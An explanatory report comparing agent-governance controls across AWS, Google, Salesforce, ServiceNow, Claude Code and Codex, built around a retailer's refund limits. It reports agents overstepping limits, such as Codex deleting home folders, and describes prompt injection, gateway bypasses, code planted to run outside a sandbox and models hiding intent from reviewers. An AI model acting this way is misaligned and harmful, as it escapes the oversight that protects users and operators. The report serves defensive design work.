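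The gateway applies the policy exactly, using results from probabilistic filters. A policy can refuse every call that the filter flags for prompt injection, but the filter may miss an attack or mistake an honest complaint for one.

The filters are still useful against a planted request for $150, which the amount limit lets through. If an attacker hides the request in the notes on an order, a filter might recognise it when the order tool returns the notes. If the retailer keeps the filter in a separate forbid policy, the $200 limit still applies when the filter misses an attack. At launch the filters were available in five regions, but not in Frankfurt or Ireland, which already had Policy.

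### Calls that bypass the gateway

Amazon's policies apply only to calls that pass through the gateway, and a tool inside the agent's own code can run without it. If the agent also has a key to the payment service, it can call the service directly and bypass both the Cedar policies and their log. The retailer can prevent this by having the payment service accept only the gateway's credentials and by keeping other keys away from the agent.

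The gateway also cannot control what a tool does after receiving a permitted call. The insurance agent in AWS's interceptor post can send broad database queries, so the database limits each user to the rows they may see. A refund tool that accepted only an order number and calculated the amount itself would present a similar problem, because the call would contain no amount for Cedar to check.

### Google's identities and access rules

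Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform also has a gateway, but it covers more of the agent's network traffic. Amazon's gateway is an entrance to the tools a customer has connected to it. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a network entry and exit point for agents, and says that Google's managed environments route agent traffic through it automatically. If the refund agent ran in one of these environments and tried to call an unknown payment service directly, the gateway would block the call by default. An agent running elsewhere would not have the same protection for its outgoing calls.

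Google automatically gives agents on its managed services an identity that follows SPIFFE, an open standard for naming software, and comes with a digital certificate. According to Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview*, the agent proves its identity to the gateway with this certificate, and Google ties the agent's access token to it. Someone who copied only the token could not use it from another machine. In Google's access rules, the principal is this agent identity, whereas in an AgentCore rule it may be the employee whose token the agent presents.

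By default, the gateway allows traffic only to destinations that an administrator has authorised. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* explains that a policy can contain both allow and deny rules, and that deny overrides allow. Rule conditions are written in Common Expression Language (CEL), which can express a rule such as "this agent may use tools labelled read-only". Administrators can test the rules in a dry-run mode before enforcing them.

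These rules can't take the amount of a refund into account. Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* lists everything a condition can mention, including the server, the tool's name and whether the tool's developer has labelled it read-only or destructive. The list does not include the values in a tool call. A rule that lets the agent use `process_refund` would therefore allow refunds of $150, $600 and $1,500.

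### A language model as the judge

Google handles amounts through another feature, semantic governance. The administrator writes a rule in English, such as Google Cloud's example, "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." A language model reads the rule, the conversation and the proposed tool call, then returns "allow" or "deny". Google does not translate the rule into code. With a limit of $200, the model should allow the $150 refund and deny the other two.

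Amazon uses a language model once, to turn a plain-English rule into a draft policy that people can read and test before any agent uses it. Google's model interprets the plain-English rule again for every proposed call. This avoids errors in translating the rule into a policy and can handle conditions that are hard to reduce to fields, but each check uses additional tokens and the answer may vary. Amazon's method is better suited to a simple dollar limit.

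The two systems also check tool calls at different points. Google's gateway examines the model's response before it reaches the agent and removes any tool call that the judge denies. Amazon's policy engine checks the call that the agent actually sends to the tool. If a bug in the agent's code changed $150 to $1,500 after the model responded, Amazon's policy engine would check the new amount, but Google's semantic check would already have approved the old one.

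By default, Google's judge also checks whether a proposed call matches what the user requested. This helps when a malicious email contains instructions for an office assistant to forward someone's messages. It is less useful for refunds, where the user is a customer who may be attempting fraud, because a call that issues a dishonestly requested $150 refund still matches the request.

Semantic governance has no verdict for "wait" either. Google suggests using it to verify approvals before an agent submits an invoice, and a similar rule could cover refunds above $200. The judge would have to decide whether the conversation contains a real approval. A customer could write that a supervisor had agreed, so the retailer would be better off keeping approvals in a system that customers cannot write to.

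### Which rules could move

Both designs check calls outside the agent's code, refuse access by default, let prohibitions override permissions and offer a way to test rules before enforcing them. Both can read MCP calls and restrict an agent to named tools. A rule that lets the refund agent issue refunds but not delete accounts could move from Amazon to Google after someone rewrote it in CEL and replaced the principal's name. Other rules would need more than a change of syntax.

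| Rule | Amazon's Cedar and Dogwood | Google's CEL access rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the refund agent may use the refund tool | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds may not exceed $200 | Yes, if the amount is in the call | No, since conditions cannot read the amount |
| A refund needs an earlier approval | Yes, with a temporal policy | No, since conditions cannot read earlier calls |
| The agent may not use any tool labelled destructive | No, so an administrator must name the tools | Yes |
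| The agent may not contact unknown services | Only if its calls go through the gateway | Yes, for agents whose traffic Google routes |

A retailer that moved its refund agent to Google could rewrite the $200 limit in English for semantic governance, but a model would then judge each refund instead of a fixed comparison. To keep the fixed comparison, the retailer could run its own rule checker. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes how the gateway can hand decisions to a customer's software, which could use Cedar because Cedar is open source. The retailer would have to ensure that the gateway sent the body of each call, because one of Google's settings evaluates only the headers, which do not contain the refund amount.

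## Salesforce and ServiceNow: permissions taken from business software

Amazon's and Google's gateways handle the $340 refund as a message sent to a tool. Salesforce can store it as a record linked to a customer, an order and a support case. The retailer has probably already decided which employees may open such records and who approves large payments. ServiceNow sells software mostly for internal work, such as IT requests. Both Salesforce and ServiceNow apply a company's existing permissions to its AI agents.

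### Whose permissions an Agentforce agent has

An Agentforce agent works in Salesforce as a user, and which user depends mainly on where people reach the agent. If an employee opens it while logged in to Salesforce, it acts under the employee's account with the same access. A chat agent on a public website has no logged-in employee, so it runs under an account that an administrator creates for it. Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce, lists this account among the first things to set up.

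Salesforce checks three kinds of permission on the account. Object permissions cover a whole type of record, so an account might be able to read orders but not delete them. Field permissions cover parts of a record, such as the price on an order. Record access, which companies set through sharing rules and the staff hierarchy, determines which particular orders the account can open.

The agent also needs an action, a piece of logic it can call. Developers write actions in Apex, Salesforce's programming language, or assemble them in Flow, its visual automation tool. Each agent has subagents for different jobs, and each subagent has its own list of actions. (Salesforce called subagents "topics" until April 2026, according to its product managers Kharrat and van Leuken.) A router picks the subagent, and the model then chooses an action from that subagent's list. A refund subagent can't delete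 an order if its list has no action for doing so, even if its account has permission.

An action can also do more than the account permits, because developers can write Apex that runs in "system mode", which ignores the user's object and field permissions. An administrator who reviews only the account could therefore underestimate what the agent can do, so someone also has to read the code for its actions.

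An agent with its own account can become a confused deputy, a program that uses its access on behalf of someone who lacks it. In *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026), Obsidian Security says the most serious risk is an agent that can read a whole class of records, such as every sales deal, and answers questions from employees who can't open those records themselves. Obsidian sells security products for this market, but the risk follows directly from how agent accounts work. Obsidian also says Salesforce's standard logs record what an agent did but not what it was authorized to do, so an investigator would have to work out its permissions separately.

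These permissions also do not control where data goes after the agent has read it. In September 2025 the security company Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw that could make an Agentforce agent send customer data to an outsider. Access checks would not have stopped the leak, because the agent had permission to read the data. Salesforce responded by restricting agents to a list of trusted web addresses.

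### What Agent Script guarantees

Suppose the retailer wants its agent to verify customers before discussing their orders. A prompt can't guarantee that sequence, as Shrivastava (2026) notes in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* on Salesforce's developer blog. In a post promoting its solution, Salesforce puts the success rate of such instructions at 95% and calls a 5% failure rate "a dealbreaker" for order returns. This is a marketing figure, but if it held for the refund agent, 50 of every 1,000 cases would go wrong.

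Salesforce's solution is Agent Script, a language that combines fixed steps with instructions for the model. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, logic after an arrow (`->`) runs the same way every time. Text after a vertical bar (`|`) goes into the model's prompt. A simplified refund subagent might include this:

```
reasoning:
  instructions: ->
    run @actions.get_refund_due
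      with order_id = @variables.order_id
      set @variables.amount = @outputs.amount
    if @variables.amount > 1000:
      | Explain that you cannot issue this refund.
    else:
      | Apologise and offer a refund of {!@variables.amount}.
  actions:
    issue_refund: @actions.issue_refund
      with order_id = @variables.order_id
      available when @variables.amount <= 1000
```

When the customer writes about the coffee machine, the software looks up the order, stores $340 and compares it with 1,000. It then builds the prompt from the text that applies and calls the model, which writes the reply and decides whether to use `issue_refund`. For a $1,500 order, the last line removes `issue_refund` from the model's list of actions, so the model can't call it even if the customer is persuasive.

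These guarantees have limits. A script can specify when the agent switches from one subagent to another or, as Salesforce's *Get Started with Agent Script* explains, let the model decide. If the model decides, it might never switch to the subagent that contains a check. The model also writes the replies, so it could promise a customer $1,500 that it cannot pay. The script's conditions apply only to the agent they belong to, so if an administrator gives the refund action to a second agent, the $1,000 condition does not apply there.

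Salesforce says customers can't directly access the software that runs the compiled script. The retailer can read its own script and test the agent's behaviour, but it has to rely on Salesforce to carry out the steps as written.

### The refund rule as a business process

The dollar limits are safer inside the refund action, where they apply whichever agent calls it. Suppose the retailer stores each refund as a record with an order, an amount and a status. The agent calls a Flow and supplies only the order number. The Flow then does the following:

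1. It looks up what the customer paid for the broken item and adds any earlier refunds on the same case.
2. If the total is $200 or less, it creates the refund record and tells the payment provider to pay.
3. If the total is above $200 but no more than $1,000, it creates the record as "pending" and submits it for approval.
4. If the total is above $1,000, it refuses.

The $340 refund stops at the third step. Salesforce has offered approval processes since long before AI agents, and the retailer may already use one for refunds that its employees request. The process sends the record to a supervisor and can start the payment once the supervisor approves it. The agent does not have to keep the conversation open while the supervisor decides.

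Salesforce also locks a record while it awaits approval, so the agent can't change the amount. This has much the same effect as the fingerprinted approvals in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*. The agent's account should have no permission to edit refunds directly, because otherwise the agent could mark its own request as approved. The Flow can still create and update the records, since Flows, like Apex, can run with wider access than the user has.

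Because refunds are records, the Flow can add them up over any period, whereas Amazon's running totals restart with each session. If a customer requests $150 on Monday and another $150 on Tuesday for the same case, the Flow calculates a total of $300 and sends the second request to a supervisor. The retailer could instead total refunds by customer or by month. With any of these totals, simultaneous requests could get past the check, as they could with Amazon's temporal policies.

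The retailer can set the upper limit with a validation rule, a formula that Salesforce checks when someone saves a record. A rule that rejects any refund above $1,000 would also catch an employee's mistake or a faulty connection from another program.

The clause about customer records is harder to apply because the website agent's account serves every customer and may need access to all their records. The agent's actions must then return only the current customer's orders, and they must get that customer's identity from a verified login, not from the model.

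Agentforce Coworker, Salesforce's assistant for employees, asks the user to confirm each change to a record. It uses the employee's own permissions but checks them only after the employee confirms, according to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*. Because the same employee could request a $340 refund and confirm it, the retailer would still need the approval process on the refund record to require a supervisor's approval.

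### How ServiceNow narrows an agent's roles

ServiceNow assigns users roles that carry permissions. Access control lists (ACLs) determine which roles may read or change particular data. Agents are subject to the same ACL limits as ordinary users, according to ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control*.

ServiceNow also uses ACLs to decide who may start an agent. Its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* warns that customers often mistake these rules for limits on what the agent does once it is running. Those limits come from the identity the agent runs under.

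By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity of whoever started it. A feature called role masking can then limit the agent to roles that are both on that person's account and on the agent's approved list.

Suppose a manager has roles for cases, refunds and staff records. The manager starts a workflow whose list allows cases and refunds, and the workflow calls an agent whose list allows refunds and purchasing. The agent gets only the refund role. It can't gain the purchasing role because the manager doesn't have it. Before each component starts, ServiceNow checks whether the remaining roles are enough to use it. Administrators can trace where a request failed.

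The alternative is an "AI user", an account whose roles stay the same whoever starts the agent. Role masking does not apply to it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* advises using the default unless there is a specific need, such as an agent that requires more access than the person using it. An AI user carries the same risk that Obsidian describes at Salesforce. If a workflow runs as an AI user, the agents it calls check the AI user's roles, so the employee's own limits no longer apply after the first step.

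ServiceNow now denies access to agents that have no ACLs, but its *Deny-by-default ACL configuration* describes this setting for freshly reset instances (an instance is one customer's copy of the software). The setting may not apply to older instances, so companies using them have reason to check each agent individually.

All of these checks depend on ServiceNow identifying the user correctly. Role masking can limit the damage an impersonator does, but it cannot detect the impersonation. In January 2026 the security company AppOmni disclosed a flaw that had let outsiders impersonate a ServiceNow user and run AI agents with that person's authority. ServiceNow had already updated most of its hosted instances in October 2025, and said it knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

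### Supervised tools and runaway agents

ServiceNow's approval requirement is a setting on each tool. A person must approve a supervised tool's action before it happens, while an autonomous tool runs without waiting. A supervised refund tool would therefore hold a $20 refund as well as the $340 one. The retailer could avoid this with two tools, an autonomous one capped at $200 per refund and a supervised one capped at $1,000.

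The retailer should also check who gives the approval. The AI Agent Index entry on ServiceNow describes agents that seek approval from their user, who may be the same employee who wants the refund. ServiceNow's ordinary approval workflows, which many companies already use for requests such as new laptops, would be a better way to get a supervisor's approval.

For some of its own agents, ServiceNow decides which actions need human approval. Its AIOps specialist investigates alerts from a company's computer systems and suggests repairs, but a human operator must activate each repair, according to ServiceNow's *Highlights for all Brazil features and products*. The agent can close alerts without approval, and supervisors can review these afterwards. The approval requirement therefore does not cover every decision that matters, because a wrongly closed alert could delay a repair.

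A separate control detects automatic triggers that keep starting the same agent on the same record. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* gives the default thresholds as five runs per record in 24 hours, 25 affected records and three consecutive days. Together, these would allow about 375 repeated runs before the control took action. By default, that action is only a warning, and an administrator has to change the mode before the software can disable the trigger. The retailer would want much lower thresholds for a refund agent.

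### What AI Control Tower can observe and what it can block

AI Control Tower, which ServiceNow now calls the Super Intelligence Control Tower, is the company's control plane and one of several competing products. It lists a customer's agents, models and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through MCP), with their owners, risks and costs. It also routes new agents through approval before deployment. According to ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes*, the product first appeared in May 2025, began finding agents on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds that August, and added a connector for Salesforce in March 2026.

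ServiceNow only needs to read another vendor's data to list that vendor's agent, but to stop the agent it needs either a switch on the vendor's platform or control of a route the agent's calls must take. The table combines the connectors and stopping controls from ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* for the Zurich version of its platform.

| Where the agent runs | What Control Tower can observe | Whether its kill switch covers the agent |
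| --- | --- | --- |
| ServiceNow | The agent, its access and its activity | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock and AgentCore | The agent and, if connected, traces of its activity | Yes |
| Google Vertex AI | The agent and, if connected, traces of its activity | Yes, with limited support |
| Microsoft Azure | The agent and, if connected, traces of its activity | Not listed |
| Salesforce | The agent | Not listed |

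The kill switch can also revoke an agent's session tokens through Okta, a company that manages logins.

ServiceNow's AI Gateway offers another way to block agents, including those on platforms that the kill switch does not cover. The gateway carries MCP traffic between agents and tools, and ServiceNow says that pausing an MCP server immediately blocks all traffic to it through the gateway. Every agent that uses the server then loses access, including those that are working properly. ServiceNow has since added controls for individual tools, so a company can block one tool without pausing the whole server.

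ServiceNow's gateway would not help with the Salesforce refund agent described above, because the agent calls a Flow inside Salesforce and that call never passes through the gateway. Control Tower could list the agent, but somebody would have to disable it in Salesforce. Salesforce's integration product, MuleSoft, has its own kill switch, which cuts an agent off from its language model. According to MuleSoft, a person must review the suspicious activity first, and the switch works only if the agent reaches its model through a MuleSoft proxy.

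ServiceNow has at times advertised these controls before they were ready. At its conference in May 2026, chief executive Bill McDermott promoted several "kill switches", but LeMagIT's *AI Control Tower* reported that only the pause on MCP traffic was active. Around the same time, the company demonstrated a workflow that responds to a prompt injection by disabling the agent and its tools, with or without human approval. TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* reported that the workflow was due to ship in August. The switch for individual agents has since appeared in the release notes.

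AI Passport, announced in October 2026, is one of two newer features that would let ServiceNow's rules affect more agents on other platforms. It is a signed credential specifying what an agent may do. According to Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport, and limits on what they can do* (2026), penalties for an agent that exceeds its scope could range from restriction to shutdown, and authority narrows each time one agent passes it to another. Release is planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Exame's *Quem controla os agentes de IA?* (2026).

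ServiceNow claims that the passport prevents agents from acting outside their scope. This works only if other software checks the passport. A payment service that doesn't check passports would still accept an agent's out-of-scope request. ServiceNow is building one such check with the chipmaker Nvidia, and says other companies can build their own from open specifications.

The other feature is a link to Amazon's AgentCore that would let a company write a policy once and apply it on both platforms. In the December announcement, ServiceNow (2026) gave the example of a limit on how much a team's agents may spend on language models. It said the link was still in development with selected customers. If the link eventually supports limits on values inside tool calls, the retailer could write its $200 limit in ServiceNow and have Amazon's gateway enforce it.

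Techzine reports that vendors have repeatedly said that agents on other companies' platforms are very hard to monitor and manage because no standard exists for doing so. ServiceNow's president, Amit Zavery, similarly conceded that "no single solution, no matter how powerful, can see everything" when the company launched an alliance with Anthropic, AWS, OpenAI and others.

### Refunds outside Salesforce's records

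Salesforce's design suits the refund rule because the software stores the facts the rule depends on. A refund record shows which customer and order the money is for, what the customer has already received and whether a supervisor agreed. Microsoft's directory has none of this, and Amazon's gateway has only part of it.

The same design fails when a refund leaves no record in Salesforce. The retailer's agent for delivery complaints runs on Amazon, and if it refunds a customer $150 directly through the payment provider, the Flow's total will be $150 too low. ServiceNow's Control Tower could list both agents, but that would not correct the total. The retailer could solve this by giving only the Salesforce Flow access to the payment provider's refund function. The Amazon agent would then have to request refunds through Salesforce, where they would count towards the same limit.

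## Claude Code and Codex: approval prompts and sandboxes

Salesforce and ServiceNow can reuse permissions that a company set up years ago for its staff, but a coding agent has much less to start from. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and test software by running commands on a developer's own computer, where they could reach most of what the developer can. One command might delete a folder, install a program or upload a file, and nobody can list every useful command in advance. Both products therefore began by having the developer approve or refuse actions the agent proposed. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists "suggest" among the early Codex presets. In that preset, the agent could read files but had to ask before it changed anything.

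Approving each action works less well when the developer is away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that requiring approval for every file change and command is a safe default, but prevents people from starting a large task and walking away. Some customers now run agents overnight, when a prompt would stop the work until morning. Both vendors have since handed most of these decisions to software. By default, Claude Code relies mainly on a second language model that reviews risky actions. Codex relies mainly on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach.

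### Rules and modes in Claude Code

Claude Code compares each proposed action with three lists of rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule makes it wait for the user's approval, and an allow rule lets it run. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If a developer denies every command for Amazon's cloud with `Bash(aws *)`, a narrower rule allowing `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored files, has no effect. (Bash is a program that runs typed commands.) The software around the model applies these rules, so nothing in the prompt can change them.

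Command rules match text, so they cover a command as the model usually writes it. Anthropic recommends adding the sandbox when a restriction must always hold.

If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and later documentation.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus edits and common file commands inside the project folder |
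| Plan | Reading and exploratory commands, with no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Most actions, subject to the rules and an automatic review |
| Don't ask | Reading and actions approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything; Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments |

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on three paid plans on 14 August 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. Later versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

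In auto mode, Claude Code takes these steps:

1. It applies the user's rules but sets aside allow rules broad enough to run any program, such as one for every Python command.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. Exceptions include the folder's version history and Claude Code's own settings.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, the second model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the contents of files or web pages, so text planted there can't address it directly.
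4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a developer types "don't push", the classifier should block code uploads until the developer lifts the limit. The limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, so Anthropic advises using a deny rule for any limit that must always hold.

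Claude Code's sandbox is optional. When it is on, the operating system restricts which files and network addresses shell commands can reach, but Anthropic notes that file tools and MCP servers still run outside the sandbox. To restrict those too, users have to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

Many of these choices can be locked through managed settings, which users can't override. Administrators can fix the starting mode, remove auto or bypass mode, or have Claude Code ignore every permission rule except their own.

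### The Codex sandbox

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox mode limits what a command can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask. The three sandbox modes are `read-only`, which allows no changes, `workspace-write`, which allows changes in the project folder, and `danger-full-access`, which removes the restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, newer versions can combine file and network limits in a named profile.

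Codex recommends `workspace-write` with the network off for folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, and `read-only` for other folders. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the default still lets commands read widely outside the project because compilers and other tools need files from elsewhere on the computer, and blocking them would break ordinary work. Commands may therefore also be able to read files containing passwords or access keys, although they can't upload them directly without network access.

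Under the usual approval policy, `on-request`, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under `never` it doesn't ask, but the sandbox stays in place. A granular policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects the others. OpenAI retired a stricter policy, `untrusted`, in August 2026. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that `untrusted` prompted for every command that changed something, even if the sandbox already restricted the command.

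Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. With the Auto-review setting on, a second Codex agent answers eligible requests instead. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. The reviewer judges only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, so anything the sandbox allows runs without review.

A sandboxed action can still do harm later. In OpenAI's example, an agent plants malicious code in the project's copy of Prettier, a code formatter. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox.

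Administrators can limit which sandbox modes and reviewers staff can choose. OpenAI permits only the two restricted modes in its own configuration and requires approval for unfamiliar internet addresses.

### Installing a package and deleting a folder

Suppose a developer asks each agent, running on its default settings, to get an old project working. The agent has to download packages the project already lists as dependencies. Claude Code sends the command to its classifier, whose default instructions allow installing listed packages, so the work continues. Codex stops and asks the developer, because the download needs network access.

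The agent then decides to delete a folder of old test data inside the project, and the results are reversed. Codex's sandbox permits the deletion because it is a change within the project folder. Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, unless the developer has specifically named that deletion.

| Action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex in a version-controlled folder |
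| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a source file in the project | Runs | Runs |
| Install a package the project lists | Normally runs after review | Waits for the developer |
| Delete an existing folder in the project | Normally blocked after review | Runs |
| Delete the user's home folder | Asks, then refuses after two minutes without an answer | Waits for the developer |

In Claude Code's Manual mode, all four actions would normally need the developer's approval. The defaults differ because Codex's sandbox checks what an action would access, while Claude Code's classifier also checks what the action would do. A company using both products cannot assume that an action needing approval in one will need it in the other.

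The last row is a realistic case. In July 2026, 24tv.ua's *Будьте обрежені* reported that Codex had deleted some users' home folders when they ran it with full access and automatic review off. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model had tried to use the system's home-folder setting for a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder. The default sandbox would have blocked that command because it reached outside the project. OpenAI promised clearer warnings about full access and more safeguards.

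### How carefully people read approval prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as people answer one request after another. Developers' own accounts suggest it is common. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they skimmed them.

Developers who review code carefully do not always review approval prompts as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and the survey site Prolific, so the percentage may not hold for developers in general, but the result is still informative because it compares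 two habits in the same people.

Usage data are harder to interpret. Anthropic earlier reported that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a user who read each prompt carefully might approve nearly all of them. Anthropic contrasts the 3% rejection rate with the 39% of plans that users reject, which suggests that people do object to some requests. However, a developer may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, not because it is dangerous.

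Anthropic's experiment tests attention more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases its classifier blocked a command that the tester approved, and the reverse happened in only six.

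The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why they blocked so few early on. They may have been less careful than they would be at work because the environment was artificial and none of their own files were at risk.

Sandboxes and classifiers can remove most of the prompts. In internal use at Anthropic, the sandbox cut them by 84%, a figure from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). OpenAI's figures separate the effects of the sandbox and the reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company:

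- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. It stopped and asked the user in the remaining three cases.

The sandbox therefore avoided a prompt for about 93% of actions, and the reviewer removed all but three of the remaining 720 prompts. These proportions depend on the work and how each sandbox is set up.

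### Whether fewer prompts mean less oversight

Hightower (2026), a commentator on AI engineering, objects that the developer who used to approve each command "leaves the loop" and a classifier takes over. A company might think a person is supervising its agent when nobody has looked at it for hours.

The vendors answer that constant prompting was already failing as oversight, partly because it drives people to turn the checks off. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and nearly half of active command-line users had allow rules broad enough to let almost any command run without a prompt. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with `python`. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises narrow exceptions instead, such as one for the command that runs a project's tests.

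Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have used Manual for riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

The automatic reviewers make mistakes too. After the safety company Apollo Research helped Anthropic strengthen its classifier, the classifier still missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to defeat it. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings.

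Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, is weak evidence for auto mode. None of its 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a larger difference to Codex, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

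The evidence supports replacing routine prompts that people barely read. It doesn't show that a classifier is better than an attentive expert who sees only a few important requests, because nobody in these studies reviewed requests that way. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI warns that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or cause damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks.

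People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage records, in which experienced users more often turned on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more. This kind of supervision requires someone to be watching, so it doesn't work for overnight runs.

### The refund rule with "ask" built in

Suppose the retailer builds its refund agent with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on top of Claude Code's software, and connects the refund tool through MCP. The three kinds of rule match the refund rule's three possible results (pay, wait or refuse), whereas Amazon's Cedar can only permit or forbid. However, the refund amount is harder to express in these rules.

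An ask rule can name the refund tool, but it would hold every refund for approval, as ServiceNow's supervised setting does. Claude Code's rules can sometimes match a value inside a call, but only as exact text or with a wildcard, so they can't express "more than 200". For example, the pattern `1*` would match 150 as well as 1500. Claude Code also skips rules of this kind in settings files when they apply to MCP tools, so only deny rules supplied at startup can match values in calls to those tools.

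Codex has the same problem. Its rules determine whether a command is allowed, needs approval or is forbidden, based on how the command begins. If the developer labels the refund tool destructive, Codex requires approval for every call, whatever the refund amount.

Both products also accept written policies for their automatic reviewers. A retailer could write a rule for Claude Code's classifier never to allow a refund above $1,000, but a model would judge whether each refund broke the rule, as in Google's semantic governance. Codex's reviewer would consider the refund only if the call already needed approval.

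Two capped refund tools, as suggested for ServiceNow, would be more reliable, with an allow rule for the smaller and an ask rule for the larger. With Claude Code, the retailer could instead keep one tool and write a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call. Its logic would be short:

```
if amount > 1000:
    deny
else if amount > 200:
    ask
else:
    allow
```

The hook would allow a $150 refund, hold the $340 refund and refuse a $1,500 one. It can't override deny or ask rules, which Anthropic applies even when a hook allows a call. Like other limits on single refunds, it would miss a series of small refunds unless the retailer's program kept a running total.

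By default, "ask" means asking whoever is using the agent. In a coding session that is the developer, who is usually the right person to decide about their own files. In a refund system, as at ServiceNow, it might be the employee who wants the payment. The Agent SDK lets the retailer replace the prompt with its own code, which could send the request to a supervisor and wait for the answer. In unattended runs that start in Manual mode, recent versions refuse the call if the retailer provides neither that code nor another way to approve it.

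The sandbox adds little here because it can control whether a command reaches the payment provider's address but not how much money the command requests. As in the Salesforce design, the refund service should also enforce the $1,000 limit.

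## Shopping agents: who may act on another company's site

The retailer in the refund example chooses its agent, writes the agent's rules and owns the refund service. With a shopping agent, a customer chooses the agent, a technology company runs it, and the shop that owns the site may not want it there. Amazon has been in court over this since November 2025, while other companies have started to write shared rules.

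### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose Assistant can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy products. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported.

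Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. It had a useful precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Facebook could revoke an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this reasoning to AI agents.

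On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop entering Amazon customers' accounts with its AI shopping agent. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, according to The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it eight days later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and threw it out on 4 August.

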